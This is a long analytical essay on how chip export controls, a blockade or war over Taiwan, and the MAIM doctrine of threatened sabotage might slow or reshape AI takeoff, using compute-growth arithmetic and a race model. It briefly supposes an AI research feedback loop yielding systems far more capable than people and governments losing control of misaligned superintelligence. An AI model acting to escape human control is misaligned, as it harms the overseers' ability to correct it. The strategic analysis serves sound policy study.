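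The case that the controls backfired is stronger, though it has the same weakness. A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to use less compute, and Chinese developers have continued to find ways to do so. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, says that GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performs as well as models with two to three trillion. But Chinese developers publish many of their techniques, and American companies can use the same techniques on far more chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released seven months after R1, slightly outscored it on similar compute.

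Some of the efficiency may have come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers generated by a more capable one. This saves compute because another developer has already trained the more capable model. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the frontier in its later stages of training than in pretraining. This is what one would expect from a developer that is short of chips but has access to American models' answers.

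A rough calculation suggests that borrowing and efficiency together shorten the lag by about half a year. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute. If effective compute grows 12x a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would be about thirteen months behind. Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost the same score in March 2025.

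### Two squeezes on Chinese developers

American companies have been detecting and blocking distillation. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date partly because these safeguards had improved. The company had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on remote access could delay it until early 2027 or later.

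Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. This is the most concrete estimate of what the November rule might do, but it comes from people close to a company that would like the rule relaxed. It also assumes a complete cut-off, while BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

Even if the estimate is correct, Moonshot's added delay could stay at six months or lengthen. It stays at six months if Moonshot loses its overseas chips once and its chip supply then grows as fast as before. It lengthens if the supply also grows more slowly from then on. For example, a company that starts six months behind and progresses at half its rivals' speed is a year behind after one year and eighteen months behind after two. Which happens depends largely on how fast China can make memory chips.

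The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the distillation crackdown as hitting the same companies at the same time. This makes their effects hard to study separately, though which of them works matters for takeoff. A company blocked from distilling needs chips to discover for itself what it used to copy, so each restriction makes the other more damaging. Distillation also can't put a follower in the lead, since it copies a model that already exists. If Chinese progress has depended heavily on distillation, a faster American takeoff would have sped up China's progress too, while keeping it behind, and effective safeguards against distillation would end that effect.

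### The American side of the ledger

When demand for AI chips exceeds supply, export controls change who owns the chips but leave the total about the same, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the world's output of AI chips was limited by memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Controls would slow the US too if they left Nvidia with unsold chips and less money to develop new ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained about the lost Chinese market, and Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year.

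As a rough illustration, suppose that without controls American companies would buy 75% of new AI chips and Chinese companies 20%, and that controls move three quarters of the Chinese purchases to America. If the shift lasted long enough to change the companies' whole stocks, American compute would be a fifth higher than without controls, equivalent to less than a month of overall progress at 12x a year. Chinese compute would be a quarter of what it would have been, equivalent to losing 6.7 months of progress, so nearly all of the wider gap would come from slowing the Chinese companies.

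Events in the first weeks of the November rule were consistent with this. The Business Times notes that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. Prices would be likely to fall if Chinese customers had started to leave and Americans had not yet replaced them all, though over a few weeks they could have moved for other reasons.

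The effect of a longer lead on American companies' behaviour is less clear. Weaker Chinese competition could let them relax, or it could speed them up by making them richer. Chinese developers compete on price, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If such models come out half as often, American companies can charge more and buy more chips. So far, there is little sign that they are relaxing. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in September that both countries were racing ahead even as they voiced concern about the risks. American companies also compete with each other, and one that is seven months ahead of DeepSeek may be one month ahead of an American competitor.

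### Two industries doing the same work

Separation wastes effort when each side has to discover what the other already knows, and most of the waste falls on the smaller side. Suppose Chinese developers do a tenth of the world's AI research, American developers do the rest, and no work is duplicated. If all exchange stopped, American developers would lose a tenth of the ideas available to them, and Chinese developers would lose nine tenths.

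Research still flows between the two industries, mostly from China to the United States, because Chinese companies release many of their models and methods while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. An American developer can read how a Chinese competitor saved compute and do the same. So the controls may even have given American companies some research at little cost, since Chinese companies had to fund it to keep up.

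Independent work can also find things that a single community would miss. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. The Chinese developers widen the range of methods explored worldwide if they try different ones, but they will explore much less than their number suggests if they are mostly short of chips and distilling the same three American models.

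A Chinese memory industry that exists only because of the controls is also duplication in ordinary economic terms, but it adds to the world's supply of memory, which is a bottleneck for AI. Through 2028 the addition is around 1% of Nvidia's output, too small to matter. It could be large in the 2030s, in which case the controls would have increased the world's total compute, with some of it outside US control.

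### Whether a lead buys time

Supporters of controls argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead gives a country room to slow down. In the earlier formula, the time available for safety is *L*/*e*, where *L* is the lead and *e* is the follower's enmity. At *e* = 1, controls that add six months to a seven-month lead raise that time from seven months to thirteen.

The United States has several competing AI companies, so that argument is weaker than it would be for a single American project. Controls don't lengthen the leader's lead over its nearest American competitor, so the extra months are available only if all the American companies slow down together. BIS presents the November rule as a way to keep Chinese companies from training models that could help to design weapons, conduct espionage or spread disinformation, not as a way to buy time for safety.

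Critics say that controls intensify the race. Chinese officials have described them for years as an attempt to hold back their country's development, and the same suspicion now affects Beijing's response to proposals for a slowdown. In the model, the critics are claiming that controls raise *e*. Suppose China is six months behind with an *e* of 0.5, so the leader can spend twelve months on safety. Controls lengthen the lead to nine months, but they also convince the Chinese government that America would use victory to keep China down permanently, and *e* rises to 0.9. The leader can now spend only ten months on safety, two fewer than before, even though its lead has grown by half.

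Nobody has measured *e*, so the formula can't settle the dispute, but it implies that controls gain time if they lengthen the lead proportionally more than they raise the follower's fear of losing. Tit-for-tat retaliation over other goods is some evidence that this fear, or at least anger, is real. In October 2025, for example, China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need.

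The two governments can still reach agreements about export controls and keep them for a while. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended those measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies' subsidiaries. But each side was only giving the other access, and neither had to trust the other about anything hard to observe. An agreement to slow down AI would require each side to count the other's chips. The controls make this harder over time, because American officials can trace Nvidia chips through the company's sales records but have no such records for chips that Huawei makes in China.

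The case for controls is therefore stronger if takeoff comes in the next two or three years, while China still makes little of its own memory. The US could then use its lead to bargain, offering to relax the controls in return for limits that both sides can verify. By the mid-2030s, the controls may have made China resentful and independent of foreign suppliers, and its chips much harder to count.

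### How to tell slower progress from a change in who leads

China falling further behind the US wouldn't show whether AI progress as a whole has slowed. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, so American companies set the world's fastest pace. Export controls can slow that pace only by depriving those companies of something, such as money, borrowed ideas or the pressure of a close competitor. Finding out whether this has happened mostly requires evidence about America and the world market.

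| What to watch | If the controls only change who leads | If they slow AI worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| World sales of AI compute | Grow as before | Grow more slowly |
| Asian data centres that lose Chinese customers | Fill up with other customers | Stay partly empty |
| Best score on the capabilities index | Rises as fast as before, or faster | Rises more slowly |
| American use of published Chinese methods | Continues, or matters little | Dries up, and efficiency gains slow |
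| Chinese lag in months | Grows | May grow or stay the same |

The record since 2022 favours the middle column. Progress at the frontier sped up from 6 points a year to 14 in late 2024, two years after the first controls and one year after the stricter ones. Reasoning models caused that speedup, so it doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, but any slowdown the controls caused for the leader was too small to detect alongside it. The same problem will recur in 2027 if AI research is now speeding itself up, as METR believes it is at Anthropic, because that acceleration will hide any modest effect of the November rule on the frontier.

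The effect on China should be easier to see. Chinese developers rely on rented overseas chips to different degrees. If the rule works, those that rely on them most should fall behind the others after February. Chinese companies also publish many of their models, so outsiders can measure pretraining loss directly, as Ivanov did. If that loss stops falling, the developers are probably short of chips. If it keeps falling while scores on difficult tasks stall, the distillation safeguards are the more likely cause. In that case, the companies that installed the safeguards will have done more than the Commerce Department to separate the two industries.

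## A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

Export controls mostly change which country gets AI chips, but a war over Taiwan would shut the factories that make nearly all of them, leaving both American and Chinese developers short. Such a war is therefore the strongest reason to think conflict could slow AI down. The size of the slowdown would depend on how long the factories stayed shut and what developers could do with the chips they already had.

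### Where the chips come from

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62% to nearly all, because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics calculated in February 2026 that Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, not memory). That figure uses 2024 data and includes phone and laptop processors, some of which Samsung and Intel make elsewhere. Vision of Humanity gives an older figure of 92%.

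*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic in AI chips at around 90%. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that Taiwan produced virtually all of the chips needed to train and run the leading models.

TSMC's plant in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including some of Nvidia's. But it had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would have cut off those chips too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

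TSMC has since sped up its move abroad. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reported that TSMC would open a second Arizona plant earlier than planned and make more advanced chips in Japan. In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But building abroad is slow. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the Arizona project had taken twice as long as similar ones in Taiwan, according to a report quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business.

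South Korea, the obvious source of replacement chips, is close to the likely fighting, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would disrupt its ports. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Samsung as the only other major company that makes both leading-edge processors and large amounts of memory. Two of the three main memory makers are Korean, so a war could cut off much of the world's memory as well as its processors. China's own output is small, with Huawei producing less than 4% as much as Nvidia.

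### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could interrupt the supply in several ways, and they differ greatly in how long the chips would stop.

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would announce a customs rule and inspect ships bound for Taiwan. The Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* contrasts this with an armed naval blockade, which counts as an act of war. Inspectors could let most cargo through, which would keep the factories running. Chips are also light enough to leave by air. Unless Beijing chose to hold chips back, a quarantine might therefore delay them by a few weeks or not at all.

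A full blockade would stop nearly everything going in or out of Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories elsewhere to run out within weeks. It models a year-long blockade but thinks a real one would end much sooner, because somebody would break it or China would back down. If the chip factories had stood idle for lack of materials, exports could then take months to restart.

A lack of electricity is one likely reason the chip factories would stand idle. Taiwan generates 30–40% of its power from natural gas, which arrives by ship. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) found that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran raised Asian and European gas prices by about 70%, but was unlikely to interrupt chip production. TSMC's power bill was under 3% of its revenue in 2024, so it could outbid other customers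 when gas was expensive, but it could not do this in a blockade that stopped gas shipments altogether.

An invasion would do the most lasting damage. Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible and warns that even precise strikes might hit chip factories. Even if China captured the factories intact, it might be unable to run them. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say the lithography machines need constant maintenance and might not work properly for even a day without skilled technicians. ASML could refuse to service them. Engineers who opposed the occupation could contaminate the machines' optics, damage the masks that carry the chip designs, or leave.

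### How likely it is

US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification (Army Times, 2026). In the same assessment, the agencies said Chinese officials recognised that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

By October, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason was Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has left a seven-member military commission with only two active members. The other was Taiwan's 2028 election, which Beijing hopes will produce a friendlier government. If the ruling party wins again, the officials expect the risk to rise from 2028 on.

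The available market odds are higher, but they predate the officials' October view and probably leave out blockades. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, cites odds from the prediction site Manifold of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought the first figure a bit high and had bet against it. Bloomberg Economics gives no percentages, but assigns a low probability to both a war and a total blockade over the next five years. It considers a gradual increase in pressure the most likely outcome.

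China's recent military activity fits that expectation. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counted 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. The Chinese coast guard also ran two law-enforcement patrols in waters east of the island, the sort of operation a quarantine would need.

### The damage and the time to recover

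Bloomberg Economics estimated how much smaller each economy would be after one year:

| Loss of GDP in the first year | Year-long blockade | US–China war |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |

In the model, a war costs the world about $10.6 trillion. The model assumes that factories that use chips cut their output in line with the chip supply, so a blockade reduces production of advanced electronics by 60%. It also assumes that a war stops all trade between the United States and China, but that neither country strikes the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Stockpiles could make the losses smaller, but if every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the world's loss would exceed 15%.

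An earlier estimate was much higher for the United States. A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that a blockade could reduce American output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to Finviz, citing The New York Times.

These losses are a poor guide to the effect on AI, because AI depends on Taiwan far more than the overall economy does. A lack of money would also slow AI less than usual while there were few chips to buy, though it would matter more during the recovery, when the technology companies that now pay for most AI hardware would have to help finance new factories. Bloomberg Economics warns that a collapse in AI shares and investment could make American losses larger than those in its model.

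The forum post cites two estimates of how long a recovery would take. One report estimates that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other source predicts that world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they cover. Catching up with TSMC's technology is a smaller job than replacing all of Taiwan's output. The 15-year figure covers the whole industry and assumes the world would have to replace factories, specialised suppliers and engineering knowledge that took decades to build. It comes from the introduction to an interview and has no published calculation behind it.

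AI chips could recover sooner than the industry as a whole, because governments could give them priority over chips for phones and laptops at Samsung's and Intel's plants. Nvidia would still have to redesign its chips for another company's manufacturing process, have new masks made, and get through an early period when many chips were faulty. Given how long Arizona took, 20 months looks optimistic for anything like the old volume, but 15 years looks far too long for AI chips unless the war also destroyed the factories in South Korea.

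### What a halt in new chips would do

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips normally grows 2.25x a year, close to what Dean projected for *AI 2027*, and that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 6.75x a year. If new chips stop arriving but efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, effective compute grows only 3x a year, and a 6.75-fold gain takes ln 6.75 / ln 3 = 1.74 years, or about 21 months, instead of one year.

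| Illustrative case | Growth in chip stock | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Time for a normal year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 2.25x | 3x | 6.75x | 12 months |
| 62% of new chips lost | 1.48x | 3x | 4.4x | 15 months |
| 90% of new chips lost | 1.13x | 3x | 3.4x | 19 months |
| All new chips lost | 1x | 3x | 3x | 21 months |
| All new chips lost, efficiency gains a third slower | 1x | 2.1x | 2.1x | 31 months |

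If efficiency kept improving at its old pace, each month without new chips would delay AI progress by about 0.42 months. A year-long blockade would delay it by five months, and a 20-month stoppage by eight or nine. Even 15 years without new chips would delay it by only a little over six years.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If chips normally grow 3x a year, as they did in 2025, halting that growth doubles the time each step takes, because chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress at that rate.

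Efficiency gains would probably soon slow, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. After a year without new chips, the stock of chips would be 2.25 times smaller than otherwise. In Cotra's square-root model, that would cut research output by a third, because the square root of 2.25 is 1.5. The last row of the table applies that loss from the start. In reality, the loss would begin at zero and keep growing past a third, although slower research would also use up the easy ideas more slowly. If research depends more on experiments than the model implies, the slowdown would be worse.

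Chip wear would matter little in a short blockade but a great deal if the recovery took five years. AI chips typically last only a few years, but with the stock growing 2.25x a year, over half of them are less than a year old. If every chip failed after exactly five years, the world would lose only 2% of its stock after one year without replacements and 7% after two, but 18% after three and 43% after four. Owners often retire old chips because better ones are available, so they would probably keep them running longer in a shortage.

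A government could respond to the loss of chip supply by seizing the country's chips for one project. Suppose that this quadruples the largest project's compute, the low end of Berg and Ho's estimate, on the day the supply stops. For the next 20 months, the project would have more chips than the leading company would have had in peacetime, assuming that company's stock would have grown 2.25x a year. If the stock would have grown 4x a year, as those of the leading developers recently have, the advantage would last 12 months.

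So a war could slow AI worldwide while speeding up the leading project. The speedup would matter most if the war began just before takeoff. The earlier example in which takeoff lasts a year (*r* = 2) already assumed a fixed stock of chips, so losing new supplies would not lengthen it. Quadrupling the project's chips would cut it to three months. If takeoff were still five years away, the pooled project would have lost its advantage long before then, and the missing chips would delay takeoff by years.

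### Which side would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan for new AI chips. The forum post presents this as less certain, because China has also depended on Taiwanese chips, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling.

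Both can be right, because the West would lose more new chips but keep far more existing ones. At the end of 2026 the world will have roughly 60 million H100-equivalents. If American companies own about 70% of them and China about 10%, the American companies will have 42 million and China 6 million. Huawei's output would be at most 1.6 million, even if Nvidia had made all of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026. At that rate China would need more than 20 years to catch up, even if the United States made no new chips. Without foreign memory, Huawei would make even less.

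China could catch up much sooner if its output doubled every year. But in the first few years, cutting off Taiwan would mostly keep the American lead in chips from growing, as it would if Taiwan kept exporting. Even that could tempt a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect Taiwan's political status to remain Beijing's main concern, but they worry that fear of an American breakthrough in AI could add a reason to attack. That reason would be strongest before the chip plants in Arizona can operate without Taiwan, so building them to make the United States safer could also persuade Beijing that it has little time left.

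### AI as a military priority

The forum post describes a scenario in which American or Chinese leaders come to believe in AGI during a war. It predicts secret national projects, attacks on factories and data centres, and little room for safety research or agreements. Even the war with Iran, which had nothing to do with AI, led to attacks on Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, as Epoch AI notes. The post adds that the two countries could instead sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI arrives much later.

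A wartime delay might not make AI safer, for two reasons. Armies would want to use AI before anyone had tested it properly. The war would also raise enmity, the *e* in the race model. If the follower's enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the leader would have half as much time to spend on safety, even if the halt in chip supplies had postponed takeoff by a year or two.

Safety researchers would have that year or two to work with current models, which could be valuable. But the armed forces would compete with them for a fixed supply of chips, and researchers in the two countries could share little of what they learned.

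### After the chips return

A wartime lull in AI development would leave a smaller overhang of unused potential than a treaty that banned large training runs, because the chip factories would stop too and no large stockpile of idle AI chips would build up. The exception is a blockade during which Taiwan's factories kept working for a while and stored the chips they could not export.

While chip production was disrupted, researchers would accumulate ideas they couldn't test at scale, and Nvidia would design new chips it couldn't make. Several governments would probably pay for new chip factories, and Taiwan's factories might later reopen alongside them.

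Suppose the halt lasts two years and the world then spends as much on chips as it did in the last year before the war. The stock of compute was growing 2.25x a year before the war, so that last year's chips made up about 56% of it. If the old factories restart with the old designs, the stock grows only 1.56x in the first year, more slowly than before the war. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power for every year of design work, as Berg and Ho assumed, the same spending adds 1.7 times as much compute, and the stock grows 1.9x. If the world also has twice as many factories and enough money to run them at full capacity, the stock grows 2.9x. With efficiency growing 3x, effective compute grows about 8.6x, compared with 6.75x before the war.

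The stock would still be only about a quarter of what it would have been without the war. In this example, conflict delays the start of takeoff, but compute then grows faster than before only if the world has both built new factories and designed better chips. The value of the extra preparation time depends on how people use it, and if growth does speed up, developers might have to manage it just as their models reach the level of human researchers.

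If software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop, takeoff could begin during the war, before the chip supply recovers, in a national project running on seized hardware. The later surge of new chips would then go to AI systems already far more capable than people.

### The war that most forecasts leave out

In most AI forecasts that include a war over Taiwan, the war is about AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading the island because of the American advantage in compute. In another scenario, described in the forum post, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The post's author objects that China might attack much earlier, over Taiwanese politics or Xi's wish to secure his legacy, before either government paid much attention to AGI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out both kinds of war.

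Leaving a war over Taiwan out of a takeoff forecast may barely change the central estimate. A 15% chance of a war that delays takeoff by three years makes the average forecast only about five months later. It has a larger effect on the chance of a long delay, so a forecaster who gives a date range but ignores war will usually put too little weight on the late end.

The post's argument was stronger when it appeared, because some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* then expected superintelligence in the 2030s, which left many years for a war to come first. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder is now mid-2028, close to when American officials think the risk of an invasion could rise. Taiwan votes in January 2028, a few months before a company on Kokotajlo's schedule would automate its programming.

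Forecasters can't treat the two risks as independent either. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, rapid American progress in AI makes an attack more likely, so the chip supply is in most danger when AI is advancing fastest.

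## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which governments would deliberately slow AI by threatening to disable any project that could give a rival lasting dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into control over everyone else. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from seeking that control.

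The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate deters a nuclear attack. But MAIM relies on attacking before the rival has superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The threats form an escalation ladder. A government first spies on the project, then moves on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

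The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human researchers. This point is close to the start of takeoff. The threat can slow takeoff only if rivals can see the project, can damage it in time, roughly agree on what triggers an attack, and believe that the attack will come.

### Seeing the project

Satellites can find large data centres, and spies can track chip purchases. But data centres and chips are poor guides to progress, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), because a better algorithm may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Monitoring can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake the effort for a superintelligence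 project and recommend an attack.

METR needed inside access to judge how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would have to steal the same evidence. That may not be hard, since Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. American spies would have more trouble in China, where the state faces fewer limits on surveillance. This partly helps the doctrine, because the United States is both the country most likely to reach takeoff first and the easier one to watch. But the spies watching it could also steal algorithms and speed up their own country's research.

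Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but couldn't get them without a working threat. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't make the threat more workable.

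### Attacking in time

An attack has to come before takeoff ends. MIRI notes that some people expect recursive self-improvement to go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, which they consider plenty of time. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes nine months.

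If a rival needs two months to detect a takeoff and one more to decide on an attack, its attack would come a month after a two-month takeoff had ended. In a two-year takeoff, the rival would still have 21 months to attack.

The time left in takeoff also determines how much delay an attack can cause. If an attack destroys three quarters of the project's chips, nobody replaces them, and AI systems do all the research, the rest of takeoff will take four times as long.

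| Length of takeoff without an attack | Time left after three months | Time the rest takes after the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | Already over | None |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 9 months | 3 years | 2 years 3 months |
| 2 years | 1 year 9 months | 7 years | 5 years 3 months |

An attack would delay takeoff by three times the time remaining, so the threat is weakest when takeoff is fastest. The estimates for longer delays are too high for a single attack, because a rich country would replace many of the chips within a few years, but the attacker could strike again.

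Sabotage may not be able to destroy three quarters of a project's chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are exposed because they are huge and give off too much heat to put underground easily, but MIRI doubts that sabotage could reach enough of the hardware. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and different companies run them, which could give defenders time to cut the power before an attack spread. An attack that destroyed 11% of a project's chips with nine months of takeoff left would delay takeoff by about five weeks. Damage to a model in training might cause even less delay, since developers can return to the last good copy.

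MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other and kept going at a slower pace. The essay's author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in these exercises. These results are weak evidence, because they depend on what the players and organisers think sabotage can do. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM doesn't require a complete halt, though. They argue that it is useful even against a determined rival, because protecting a project from attack takes resources away from research.

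### Agreeing on a trigger

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI progress has no equally obvious moment. A government can let AI do a little more of its AI research each month without ever taking a step that would justify an attack. It also can't easily avoid triggering an attack while developing AI for other purposes, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too.

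Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's research speeds up month by month, and an outside observer could not easily tell when to attack.

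MIRI would set the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. If a project sets off that trigger a year before takeoff and the rival again needs three months to respond, the attack comes nine months before takeoff, so even a two-month takeoff would be too late to avoid it.

An early line would require giving up huge numbers of chips that companies already use for ordinary purposes. No government would do this just because a rival had drawn a line, so the threat of sabotage would mostly serve to enforce a negotiated limit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and think inspections would make them possible.

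### Believing the threat

An attack on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, so American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Most governments also consider AI training normal and would see bombing a data centre to stop it as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, just as mutual assured destruction came to be taken seriously though it would have sounded absurd in 1930.

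Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a rival. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a government loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and the existing balance of power at 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the government worse off by *K* than if it had stopped, racing has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − *pK*, so the threat of sabotage deters the government from racing when *K* is greater than 100(1 − *p*)/*p*.

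| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Extra harm needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 11 |
| 50% | More than 100 |
| 20% | More than 400 |

If sabotage nearly always works, the prospect of wasted money might be enough to deter a rival. If it usually fails, the attacker has to threaten something far worse than the loss of a project, such as a wider war. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without numbers, and warns that threats of punishment are more likely to escalate than threats to make a project fail. Fear of misaligned AI would make deterrence easier, because a government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would value the prize at much less than 100.

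This assumes that a government that stops its AI project keeps the existing balance of power. If the government expects its rival to continue secretly, stopping is worth less than 0, so deterring it requires an even larger threat.

### Haste, secrecy and wider war

The threat of sabotage gives a project a reason to go faster. If rivals need three months to respond, they have ample time to sabotage a takeoff that lasts a year, but not one that finishes in under three months. Because pooling chips can shorten takeoff, a government that fears sabotage has a new reason to merge its companies' projects. It could also put off full automation while it stockpiles chips and improves algorithms, then use all of them from the start. In that case, the threat would delay takeoff but make it faster once it began.

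The attacker has to hurry too. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government fears being attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent opponent, but they argue that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Secret cyberattacks add to the danger because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had disabled some of its systems.

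Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people, and advise against fortifying them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, under which the United States would protect its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM. The policy might slow a project a little, because hidden sites cost more and training across many of them is harder. It would also make chips harder to count and promises to slow down harder to check.

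Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the race could lead to war. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They also draw a comparison with Iran, but five months after they published it, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran over its alleged nuclear programme, which weakens their comparison. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

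Some RAND researchers would rather make superintelligence less frightening to the country that comes second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, partly because it would not disrupt American technological progress. Their approach would not directly slow takeoff, but it could give the leader more time for safety, because a follower that expects to survive losing has a lower *e* in the race model.

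### The data centres that Iran hit

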